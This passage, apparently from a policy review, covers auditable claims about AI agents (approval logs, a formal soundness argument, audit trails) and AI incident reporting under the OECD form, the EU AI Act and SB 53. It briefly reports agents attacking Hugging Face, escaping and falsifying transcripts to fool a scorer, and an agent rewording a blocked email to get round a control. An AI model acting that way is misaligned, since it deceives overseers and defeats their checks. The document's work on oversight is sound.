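For a claim that every action in scope met a policy, the rule allows three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the required records show that at least one action in scope broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor must name the missing record.

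The terms have to come first because an operator that has already seen an embarrassing email could define "external" so as to exclude it, and a hostile reviewer could do the reverse. Besides a claim about email approvals, Zhao and colleagues apply the method to five others that operators commonly make:

| Claim as stated | Evidence that would settle it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented" | Identifiers in the run record for the model, tool definitions and controls, which match the versions in force | Whether documentation of the model covers the system's controls |
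| "Every external action is logged" | A match in both directions between the log and an independent record that every such action must reach | Whether any action bypassed every recorded path |
| "The agent follows policy P" | The policy in force, applied to records of actions and approvals | Rules that need interpretation, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" | Hashes that match another party's checkpoint, and a comparison with a record the agent does not write | Whether the log is tamper-proof, and events that no second record covers |
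| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches excessive permissions" | Named versions, results for each data source beside a trivial baseline, and a rerun | Whether the result carries over to a new deployment |

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the last row with their own benchmark, CatchBench, which tests methods for spotting agents that have more permissions than their task requires. Over 1,187 configurations, a combination of five rules scored 0.654 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms. Flagging every configuration scored 0.601. The five rules' scores on the six individual data sources ranged from 0.411 to 0.961, and flagging everything scored slightly higher on two of them. A vendor could truthfully advertise 0.654, but a buyer would learn little from it about how the rules would perform on their own agents.

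### What the method borrows from auditors

Zhao and colleagues adapted their definition from assurance engagements, in which an accountant gives a conclusion on somebody else's statement. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for such work outside ordinary financial audits, lets an accountant accept an engagement only if the criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the accountant expects to be able to obtain the necessary evidence. The claim "Our agent is safe" would not meet these preconditions. The standard's equivalent of "undecidable" applies when the accountant cannot obtain enough assurance and a qualified conclusion would be inadequate. The accountant must then decline to give a conclusion or withdraw.

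Zhao and colleagues take the distinction between occurrence and completeness, which PCAOB also draws, from a second standard, ISA 315. They leave out materiality, sampling and the auditor's independence.

The IAASB requires accountants to consider materiality, meaning which errors are large enough to matter, but the rule for auditable claims leaves it out. Under that rule, a single unapproved email contradicts a claim that every email had approval, so a firm with one exception in 10,000 gets the same verdict as a firm that never asks for approval. The verdict is correct for that claim, but a buyer choosing between the two firms also needs the number of exceptions. A claim that at least 99.9% of emails had approval would distinguish them. If the auditor checked only a sample, however, the rule would need a sample size and a margin of error, and Zhao and colleagues do not provide a method for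 choosing these.

### The email example

In the example that Zhao and colleagues constructed, a firm has an agent that summarises the documents in a folder and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". It uses OAuth, a common standard for delegated access, in which a separate authorisation server issues permissions, called grants, to software. The auditable version of the claim is as follows:

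| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy | P-7, version 3: each email with an attachment to an address outside the firm must fall within a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out |
| Actions and period | Emails with an attachment that the agent sent to external addresses from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | Agent log (the agent); grant log (the authorisation server); delivery log (the mail gateway, which every external email must pass) |
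| Decision rule | The three verdicts above, with the gateway's log, if complete for March, as the evidence of coverage |

This claim is narrower than the firm's statement. It leaves out emails without attachments, so an agent that pasted a confidential document into the body of an email would not break P-7. It also lets one grant cover a batch of documents for the same recipient. A verdict of "supported" would therefore not justify the firm's statement, and the firm ought to publish the narrower claim instead.

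Zhao and colleagues then consider five states of the evidence:

| State | What the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which lets it email any address and includes an approval step | The March claim is undecidable, because a configuration does not record any emails |
| B | For an email on 4 March, the server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway logged delivery four seconds later; recipient and attachment match in all three logs | This email complied, but the auditor must still match every other delivery |
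| C | On 6 March, the agent sent an attachment to a press address; its log has a confirmation from its own chat interface, but the server's complete log has no grant | This email broke P-7, so the March claim is contradicted |
| D | For another email, the agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration | This email is undecidable |
| E | The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account; no grant matches the fourth | The fourth email is undecidable, because a person may have used the same account |

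In state E, the fourth email is a violation if the agent sent it and falls outside the claim if a person did. Having the gateway log which program sent each message could settle such cases in future.

The verdict in state C depends on the server's log being complete for the whole period in which somebody could have issued the grant. P-7 doesn't limit how early a grant can be issued, so a grant from February might cover an email in March. If the hour the firm lost in state D came before the press email, it might have contained the grant, so the press email would be undecidable too. Setting a maximum lifetime for grants in the policy would limit how far back the auditor has to look.

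### Why a confirmation is not an authorisation

The record shows only that the interface logged a confirmation under a user's account before the press email went out. Somebody apparently clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, and the firm might reasonably feel that this was what it had promised. But the software sending the email also displayed the question and recorded the answer, so it could have shown one recipient and used another, or logged a click that nobody made.

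*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), the predecessor of the IETF draft on agent identity, takes the same view. It states that confirmations in an agent's own interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and requires software to tie them to a grant from the authorisation server. For example, the server can notify the user on their phone, where they approve the request without giving the agent any credentials. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that the existing protocol for this does not fit well when an agent needs confirmation partway through a task.

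P-7, not the draft, requires a grant for every external email with an attachment. Under a looser policy that accepted a click in the chat window, the press email would not contradict the claim. The verdict would still be "undecidable" rather than "supported", because only the agent's own software recorded the click. Since a verdict depends heavily on the policy chosen, its readers should find out who wrote the policy.

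Even a valid grant does not show that the person read the attachment. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to understand the systems' limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Approving emails one at a time could encourage that bias, which is one reason Zhao and colleagues accept approval in batches. If the assistant's own software wrote the entry "approved by: staff" for the shop's £400 refund, the entry has the same weakness as the chat confirmation.

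### Why a lost log is not a violation

In state D, no surviving record contains the grant that P-7 requires. Reporting a violation would be a mistake, because the server may have logged a valid grant during the missing hour. Zhao and colleagues would have the auditor call the email undecidable and report the lost log separately, as a failure of record-keeping.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper that Zhao co-wrote, proves a related result. If a policy depends on a field missing from every relevant log entry, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent complied, however many events the log holds.

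### The formal argument

Zhao and colleagues also prove that some evidence can never support a claim. The proofs rest on four premises:

1. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log. It may leave out actions in scope, but it never records an action that it did not take.
2. Independent writers, such as the gateway and the authorisation server, accurately record what passes through them. The audited party cannot alter or forge their records.
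3. If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the approval came from the account's holder.
4. A complete record contains every event of its kind in its period.

A "world" is any history of the period, including its records, that fits these premises. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it returns "supported" only in worlds where the claim is true and "contradicted" only in worlds where it is false.

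The central lemma concerns two worlds with the same records. Let R(w) be the records that the rule takes as input in world w, and V(R(w)) the verdict it returns. If R(w₁) = R(w₂), then V(R(w₁)) = V(R(w₂)), because the verdict depends only on the records. Suppose the claim is true in w₁ and false in w₂. "Supported" would be wrong in w₂ and "contradicted" would be wrong in w₁, so a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both.

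One exception is enough to contradict a claim. Suppose the records show an email in scope, and a complete grant log contains no grant for it. Premises 1 and 2 imply that the email went out. Premises 2 and 4 imply that the log would contain any grant that covered it. The claim is therefore false in every world with these records, whatever happened to the other emails.

A verdict of "supported" is harder to reach. An auditor who has only the agent's log might see two emails, *a* and *b*, each with a valid grant. The log would look the same if the agent had also sent a third email, *c*, without a grant and left it out. By the lemma, the auditor therefore cannot return "supported". That verdict requires coverage, meaning evidence that would reveal a violation missing from the agent's log, such as the log of a gateway that every email must pass through.

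The auditor also needs independent evidence that a person approved an action's arguments, the values that determine its effect. If the server's log shows that someone approved an email but not which recipient they approved, they may have approved the actual recipient or a different one. The records would again be the same in either case, so they cannot support the claim that a person approved each recipient.

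Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints do not solve the problem of the missing email. The agent never submitted an entry for *c*, so every check succeeds in both worlds.

All three conditions are necessary, but meeting them does not guarantee support. For example, the gateway's log does not provide coverage if the agent can send mail by another route.

### When the premises fail

The first premise is false for some agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified some of their own transcripts. People falsify records too. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues adjusting the timing and content of records, or falsifying them.

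If the audited party can invent actions, an entry in the agent's log no longer proves that the agent acted. In state C, the gateway shows that an email left the firm, but only the agent's own entry identifies the agent as the sender. The auditor would need independent evidence of the sender before declaring the claim contradicted.

The negative results still hold when a premise is relaxed, because relaxing it only adds possible worlds, and any two worlds that a rule could not distinguish before remain possible. Distrusting the operator more can therefore change a verdict from "supported" or "contradicted" to "undecidable", but never the reverse.

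The second premise fails if the gateway drops messages or attributes them to the wrong sender. A more common problem may be that the writers are not independent. In the example, the firm's own IT and identity teams export the gateway's and server's logs. Those teams are separate from the one that runs the agent, which may satisfy the firm's managers. But a regulator who distrusts the whole firm should treat all three logs as the audited party's own, so their agreement cannot support the claim. An outside email company would be a better second writer. The third premise fails if someone uses a stolen password, in which case even the email in state B may have lacked genuine approval.

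The requirement that a rule never be wrong is also stricter than accounting practice. An accountant who gives "reasonable assurance" reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, not to zero. If 5,000 emails all match valid grants and one more falls in an hour whose records were lost, the claim is formally undecidable, yet a buyer has good reason to be much more confident in the firm's controls. "Undecidable" therefore does not mean that there is no evidence, and the likelihood ratios described earlier can express how strong the evidence is.

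Nobody has yet tested the method in the field. Zhao and colleagues invented the records in the email example and did not run an agent. They outline a test in which researchers would plant known violations, delete fields or whole records, and re-sign shortened logs. The researchers would then count correct verdicts and false contradictions, and measure how long each check took. Without such a test, it is unclear whether two auditors with the same worksheet would agree, or how many real claims would get any verdict other than "undecidable".

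### Audit trails and safety cases

The March claim assumes that version 3 of P-7 was in force. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a hash-chained log that could establish this kind of fact. It records human decisions, such as approvals and waivers, alongside technical events, such as training runs and changes of settings. If a bank's assistant recommended an unsuitable mortgage, investigators could use the log to see which model and instructions were live, who had approved them and whether anybody had waived a control. They would still have to work out why the assistant gave that advice, because the log shows the order of events and not their causes.

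Ojewale and colleagues built a small software library to show that the idea is feasible, but did not study how auditors would use it. They also overstate what the hash chain proves when they write that replaying it confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the trail. Replaying it confirms this only if another party has a checkpoint.

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues judge one action at a time. They ask what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. This can reveal things that checking the March claim would miss. Suppose a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent rewrites it and gets approval. The sent email would satisfy P-7, but an auditor who saw the blocked attempt might conclude that the agent had worked around the control.

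To show that such records are practical, Nian and colleagues report on a program that checks each tool call before it runs and signs a record of it. The program added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. But they built all the tools behind their evidence themselves, and have not carried out a complete audit of a deployed system.

Records of approvals can also contain too little to explain a decision. Brandes examined 25 statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content, as EU law requires. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked its work, so the count is only a rough guide. The firm's grant log would have a similar gap because it records that a person approved an email but not why.

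A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, for the broader claim that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. A safety case stays in use until the system is retired. Unlike an auditable claim, it can combine test results, design features and expert judgement. But the developer usually writes the argument, and an outsider may struggle to identify a record that would refute it.

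Auditable claims could make safety cases easier to challenge. A safety case for the document agent might rely on human approval to keep confidential files inside the firm. Auditing the March claim tests whether that approval took place. If the result is state C, the developer would have to repair that part of the argument.

### Who should bear the cost of a missing record

An auditor can report that a claim is undecidable, but a court has to find for one side. If the injured person must prove the case, a missing log helps the operator that failed to keep it. Courts can respond by drawing an adverse inference, which means assuming that evidence a party failed to produce would have hurt its case.

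In 2019, an EU expert group proposed a strong version of this for new technologies. According to Out-Law, it wanted producers to build in logging where this was proportionate, given the cost, the size of the risk and other people's rights. If the information was missing, or the victim could not get reasonable access to it, the court would presume the facts that the victim needed the information to prove, unless the defendant showed otherwise. Suppose the email in state D had leaked a client's secrets, and the client's case depended on showing that nobody had approved it. The firm would then have to prove that somebody had approved the email.

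The EU's new Product Liability Directive is narrower. It covers software and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. According to the European Parliament's summary, claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But the National Law Review reports that a court will presume a defect if the defendant fails to "disclose relevant evidence at its disposal". Mondaq's *Defective by Design* adds that the defendant can rebut this presumption, and that courts can protect trade secrets during disclosure. The quoted wording fits a log that a company withholds better than one it deleted or never kept. The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage, such as losses from personal injury, so it would probably not help a job applicant whom a recruitment tool wrongly rejected.

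The main argument for a presumption is that it removes an operator's incentive to lose damaging records, because the court assumes what the missing records would have shown. The consequences of a missing log also fall on the party that could most easily have kept it.

On the other hand, a presumption treats a firm that lost an hour of logs in a storage migration like one that deleted them on purpose. The right to rebut it helps an honest firm only if other evidence survives. Firms might also protect themselves by keeping personal data that they would otherwise delete. An employer that lawfully deleted its recruitment logs after the retention period could still face a presumption. The expert group's proportionality test addresses some of these problems, but firms would be unsure in advance which logs a court would expect them to have.

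These objections are weaker when the operator made the claim. A firm that advertises human approval of every external email has chosen to make a promise that depends on particular records. If the firm loses those records, the auditor should still call the affected emails undecidable, but the firm should stop advertising the claim until it can support it. A presumption in a lawsuit has more serious consequences and is easiest to justify when the firm had a duty to keep the log and has no good explanation for the gap.

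## Incident reports and the problem of comparing them

A regulator usually learns about a leaked email or a wrongful refund from an incident report, a structured account of a harm or near-harm connected with an AI system. Software writes a trace while the system runs, but people write an incident report afterwards, when they know how the event ended, and they choose which facts to include and state a cause. For a leaked email, the same trace could fit both a report from the firm that an employee approved the wrong recipient and a report from the client that the agent bypassed a control.

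Regulators still need reports, because nobody can read every company's traces. But reports from different companies are comparable only if the companies report the same kinds of event and use terms in the same way, and if readers know how much people used each system.

### The OECD's common form

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has designed a form for reporting AI incidents in any country. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 candidate fields from two incident databases, a portal of product recalls and the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems. They kept ten fields that appeared in at least three of the four sources and added 19 others they considered essential. Seven of the 29 fields are mandatory.

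| Dimension | Fields | Mandatory fields | Examples of optional fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 9 | Title; description; how the AI system relates to the incident; submitter; supporting material | Date; country; name and version of the system; organisations responsible |
| Harm details | 4 | Severity; type of harm | Number of people affected; financial loss |
| People and planet | 3 | None | Affected groups; effects on human rights |
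| Economic context | 4 | None | Industry; breadth of deployment |
| Data and input | 1 | None | Link to the training data |
| AI model | 3 | None | Link to the model; interaction of several AI systems |
| Task and output | 2 | None | Task; level of autonomy |
| Other information | 3 | None | Action taken; steps to reproduce the incident |

An "incident" is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard". Neither definition sets a minimum size, so the shop's mistaken £400 refund could qualify as an incident.

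Perset and colleagues made most fields optional to keep reporting simple, so a member of the public can describe a harm without knowing anything about the model's training data. But the date, the country, the system's name and version, and the companies involved are also optional, so a reader of a valid report may be unable to tell which system went wrong, or whether two reports concern the same event.

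### A wrongful arrest on the form

*From deepfake scams to biased AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, describes a real case that shows how much an incident report depends on who fills it in. A faulty facial recognition match linked an Atlanta man to the theft of an expensive handbag in Louisiana. He spent days in jail and lost thousands of dollars before investigators cleared him. The middle column of the table below gives a possible entry for each mandatory field, and the right-hand column gives an alternative that someone else could defend.

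| Mandatory field | Entry by an outside researcher | Possible entry by somebody else |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Man jailed after mistaken facial recognition match | Police arrest wrong suspect |
| Description | Software linked a man in Atlanta to a theft in Louisiana, and police arrested him | Officers made an arrest without enough checks |
| How the AI system relates to the incident | Contributing factor | Human error (the software's supplier); direct cause (the man's lawyer) |
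| Submitter | Researcher who knows the case from published accounts | Supplier, police force or the man himself |
| Supporting material | Link to a published account | Record of the search; arrest warrant |
| Severity | Serious incident | Incident |
| Type of harm | Economic; human or fundamental rights | Psychological and reputational as well |

An analyst searching for harms that facial recognition directly caused would find this case in the lawyer's version but not in the supplier's. The form allows several answers about the system's role, which helps, but some are unclear. One option is "overreliance and intentional misuse", so an officer who trusted a bad match would get the same label as a criminal who deliberately misused the software.

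The AI Act will require logs of remote biometric identification to include facts such as which image police submitted and who confirmed the match, but none of the seven answers has to include these facts. The report is most useful to an investigator if its supporting material leads to the search log, but a link to a news article is enough to satisfy the supporting-material field.

Other researchers have proposed more specialised forms. *Standardised Schema and Taxonomy for AI Incident Databases in Critical Digital Infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposes one for systems such as telecommunications networks, with fields for severity, causes and harms. More fields would add detail to reports, but the supplier and the lawyer could still disagree about the cause.

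### When EU law requires a report

The OECD form is voluntary unless a country adopts it. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report any "serious incident" to the authority in the country where it happened. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper adds that companies have widely criticised these terms as vague.

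The Act has a separate reporting duty for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. The details come from a code of practice, which companies may choose to follow to show that they comply. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, sets out the code's deadlines.

| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
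|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of the system | Provider of the model |
| Who receives the report | National authority, or in some cases the EU's AI Office | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |
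| Follow-up | Complete report, if the first was incomplete | Update every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |

For most incidents, the provider of a high-risk system must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the harm, or that this is reasonably likely. It must do so no later than 15 days after it, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. An infringement of consumer law that affects people in several countries can shorten this limit to two days.

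Article 73 also protects evidence. The provider must investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. If the shop's assistant were a high-risk system, the shop's supplier could not rewrite the assistant's instructions after an overpayment without first informing the authorities.

The code for general-purpose models goes further. The first report must cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the provider's response and any recommendation to the authorities. Later reports add a root cause analysis, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident, and any related pattern of near misses. A provider could hardly write that analysis without traces. The provider must keep the documentation for at least five years, compared with a minimum of six months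 for a high-risk system's logs.

Article 73, the reporting duty for high-risk systems, was due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that this date still holds for provisions that the amending law did not postpone. But that law postponed the duties for high-risk systems, the only systems Article 73 covers, so companies will probably have nothing to report under that article before December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that many systems already on the market by then will be subject to the high-risk rules only if their makers later modify them substantially.

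The guidance is also late. The Act required the European Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft and a template on 26 September, with comments open until 7 November. When the Commission proposed the amending law, it still listed the guidance as in preparation. The Commission also wants its approach to align with the OECD form, but a company that follows the Act's narrower definition will report far fewer events than the OECD's definition covers.

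### One attack under two laws

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, they must do so within 15 days of discovering the incident. Mayer Brown (2025) adds that if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

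The law has four categories of incident. Three depend on harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly: access to or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) that results in death or injury, harm from a "catastrophic risk", and loss of control that causes death or injury. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

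The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face harmed a company uninvolved in OpenAI's test but injured nobody. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, therefore considered only the deception category. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, and that the test was arguably not designed to elicit an attack on a real company. They doubted that the attack showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. Investigators later found that agents had falsified transcripts to fool a scorer, which strengthens the case for deception but does little to show such an increase in risk.

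Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state did not consider the threshold met. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local, the news site that published the article, that the law was not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company.

Under the EU's rules for general-purpose models, a serious cybersecurity breach has its own five-day reporting deadline, whether or not anyone has died. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the same attack was reportable in the EU and notes that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office. He warns that future incidents may not be reportable. Official counts for July 2026 could show one more incident in Europe than in California, even though both counts concerned the same agents, company and week.

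SB 53's deception category is also difficult to apply in time, because a developer may not know whether its model deceived anyone, or what the event implies about catastrophic risk, until it has finished investigating. Arnold and Llerena point out that governments want reports partly to find out such things, yet under this definition the duty to report depends on already knowing them. New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

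### Do standard forms encourage minimal reporting?

Critics worry that a company given a list of required fields may report nothing else. Counsel Stack reproduces the four items in the state's reporting mechanism under SB 53: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer could supply all four for an event like the Hugging Face attack without disclosing how the agents escaped, which safeguards were off, or whether staff had seen earlier warnings.

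Reports written without set fields would probably be harder to compare, and not necessarily fuller. If two companies write freely and only one mentions an earlier warning, a regulator cannot tell whether the other had none or left it out. A field labelled "earlier warnings" shows when a company has given no answer. The EU code makes good use of this by requiring providers to record when they lack any of the required information. The OECD form also lets national authorities make more fields mandatory.

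The more serious problem is that SB 53 combines a short form with a high threshold. It requires a few sentences about events so severe that the public would probably hear of them anyway. Arnold and Llerena argue that where a report takes little effort, the law can cover many more events. Longer forms can then apply to the worst ones. It would be better to require a brief notice of any serious loss of control, then a detailed report once the company has contained it, and to let officials demand the underlying records.

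Even good reports to California would not let outsiders compare companies. Mayer Brown notes that the state's annual public report will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. Anonymity may make companies more willing to report, but it prevents buyers from learning which developers had the incidents. In *Trust but Verify*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) concludes that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

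### Harms that build up across a population

Both laws focus on events, but some harms have no clear beginning. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) develops eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need international attention and applies them to ten cases. Five cases qualified for escalation, two for a lower-level alert and three for neither. The criteria worked well for a single severe event, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign, but were much harder to apply to cases made up of many small harms.

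People used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. Gomez and colleagues rate one such image at 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale and all the images together at 4 or 5. Their criteria cover the images as a group because one criterion combines incidents that share a root cause. SB 53 has no such rule, so 100,000 images could count as 100,000 separate events, each too minor to report.

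Their own scoring shows how hard the grouped harm is to grade. They say the case qualified because its combined severity reached the required level 4 or higher. But they also say that when they applied the scale's written descriptions, it reached no higher than level 3 in any one category of harm. The scale had no way to add up distress, loss of dignity and other harms across categories.

In a second case, OpenAI estimates that roughly 500,000 people a week show possible signs of conditions such as psychosis or mania while using ChatGPT. Counting this as an incident would create an alert that never ends, which would be useless, but excluding it would leave one of the largest possible harms out of the reports. The estimate does not show how many of these people ChatGPT harmed, since some would have had the same symptoms without it.

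Gomez and colleagues propose agreeing on a normal rate and reporting when the rate rises beyond a set limit, as banks do for fraud. Suppose the shop's assistant makes 100,000 refunds a month and normally gets about 50 wrong. If the errors are independent, chance alone would usually move the count by about 7 either way (the square root of 50). A month with 90 errors would therefore need an explanation, even if no single error cost more than £20. However, the method would miss harm that an assistant has caused at a steady rate since its first day, because that harm is already part of the normal rate.

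It is fair to say that such harms never trigger a report under SB 53, but in the EU they sometimes can. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the draft treats infringements of fundamental rights as reportable only if they interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale. Its examples include recruitment software that discriminates and biometric systems that often misidentify people from certain backgrounds. The code for general-purpose models also lets providers group similar incidents. Under the draft, a pattern of false matches would be reportable as an infringement of rights, but a single wrongful arrest might not be, even though it clearly meets the OECD's definition of an incident. A pattern also has to be noticed before anyone can report it, and a person whom recruitment software wrongly rejects sees only one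 decision.

### Three databases that rely on the news

Until official reports accumulate, most researchers count incidents in public databases. The best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID), run by a non-profit organisation; the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor (AIM); and the AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

| | AIID | AIM | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Submissions, mostly based on published reports | News articles | AIID's entries |
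| How cases get in | Editors review each one; harms, near-harms and alleged harms can qualify | Software identifies incidents and hazards in news coverage | Any case that AIID has accepted |
| Classification | People, using several sets of categories | Software | A language model, by type of risk and severity |
| Duplicates | Editors attach new reports to an existing incident | Software groups articles about the same event | Inherits AIID's decisions |

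The MIT tracker is useful for sorting AIID's cases, but it is not a second count, so if both show a rise in fraud, that is only one piece of evidence. AIM is more independent of AIID, although both depend heavily on journalists. Perset and colleagues say that AIM selects reputable outlets by their Alexa rank, a measure of website popularity that Amazon discontinued in 2022. AIM is therefore less likely to include a story from a small local paper or from a country with few widely read outlets. The broken kettle would almost certainly be missing from both databases, as would an incident inside a company unless the company or a leaker made it public.

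To remove duplicates, an analyst must decide what counts as one incident. Gomez and colleagues treated a group of Russian influence campaigns as a single case, though it corresponds to four entries in AIID. They also treated one of those entries, about false stories planted to mislead chatbots, as a separate case. An analyst could reasonably count this material as one, two or four incidents, and the choice could create or remove a trend.

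Two people may also classify the same case differently. Neither Perset and colleagues nor Gomez and colleagues measured how often this happens with their own categories, though Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge cases differently. Any such measurement should report kappa as well as percentage agreement, because coders who put most cases in one category will often agree by chance.

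### Counts without a denominator

A count of incidents means little without a denominator, the amount of use that produced them. Suppose assistant A has 40 reported incidents in 10 million conversations and assistant B has 10 in 500,000. A has four times as many incidents, but its reported rate is 4 per million against 20 for B. Under-reporting can change the picture again:

reported rate = true rate × share of incidents that somebody reports

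If A's customers report one incident in five and B's report one in 50, the true rates are 20 and 1,000 per million. An assistant with a complaints page that is easy to use can therefore look more dangerous than one whose customers have nowhere to complain. The OECD form has an optional field for breadth of deployment, with answers such as "pilot project" and "widespread deployment", but no field for the number of uses.

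Self-driving cars are the most developed example of these problems. California has long required companies that test such cars to report each year how many miles they drove in autonomous mode and how many "disengagements" they had. A disengagement occurs when the driver or the software ends autonomous mode because the technology failed or safety required it. The mileage makes it possible to calculate a rate, but disengagements depend on judgement. A cautious company whose drivers take over at the first doubt might record 50 disengagements in 100,000 miles, while a careless one records ten over the same distance. The careless company would appear five times better, and the cautious one could improve its figures by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

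The legal definition of an autonomous car also excludes a great deal of driving from California's disengagement reports. Tesla's customers in the state use its driver-assistance software over long distances, but the reports don't cover those trips because the driver remains responsible for the car.

A 2021 Standing General Order from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The original order set a lower reporting threshold for self-driving cars than for cars with driver assistance, whose crashes generally had to involve something like an airbag deployment, a hospital visit or a pedestrian. Raw totals would therefore include minor scrapes for self-driving cars but mostly serious collisions for driver assistance. NHTSA also warns that the data do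 not include the miles driven, that several companies may report the same crash, and that companies learn about more crashes if their cars send them data automatically.

Researchers can compare crash reports much better when they also know the mileage. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares the crash rates of Waymo's driverless taxis with those of human drivers in similar vehicles, on similar types of road and in the same places. It takes the crashes from reports under NHTSA's order and the mileage from Waymo's published figures. For collisions between vehicles at intersections, Waymo's rate of crashes with a reported injury was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Its overall rates of injury crashes were also significantly lower, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly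 more common.

The researchers work for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage used as the denominator, so an independent check of that figure would be valuable. The human crash rate is partly an estimate, because many people never report minor crashes to the police. Still, small errors in either figure are unlikely to explain a difference this large. The result applies to Waymo's service in the places it operated, not to self-driving cars in general.

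Even 56.7 million miles is too few to establish how the death rate for Waymo's cars compares with the average. If the cars had been involved in no deaths over that distance, the 3/n rule for samples with no events would give an upper bound of about 5.3 deaths per 100 million miles, more than four times the US average of roughly 1.2.

AI assistants have no unit of use as natural as the mile. A conversation may be a single question or a full day of work. If the shop's assistant makes ten harmful mistakes in 10,000 conversations, its rate is 1 in 1,000 conversations. If each conversation involves eight calls to the model, the same ten mistakes give a rate of 1 in 8,000 calls.

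## Public logs and the power to challenge an operator's account

A company that reports one harmful mistake per 8,000 model calls may have chosen the unit that makes its assistant look best. Outsiders can recalculate the rate per conversation if they have the underlying records, but not from the published rate alone.

### Five degrees of openness

Suppose shop A announces that 98% of its assistant's refunds succeed. A sceptic might want to recount the refunds, reclassify them by asking whether each customer received the money, or look for refunds that the shop left out. They might also want to reproduce the result by giving the assistant the same complaints. If none of these checks were possible, it would still help to know whether the shop had edited its log since the announcement. The table shows which of these challenges each degree of openness permits.

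| Degree of openness | Recount | Reclassify | Find omissions | Reproduce | Detect later edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full public records | Yes | Yes | With a second record to compare | If the same model and tools are available | Yes, from earlier copies |
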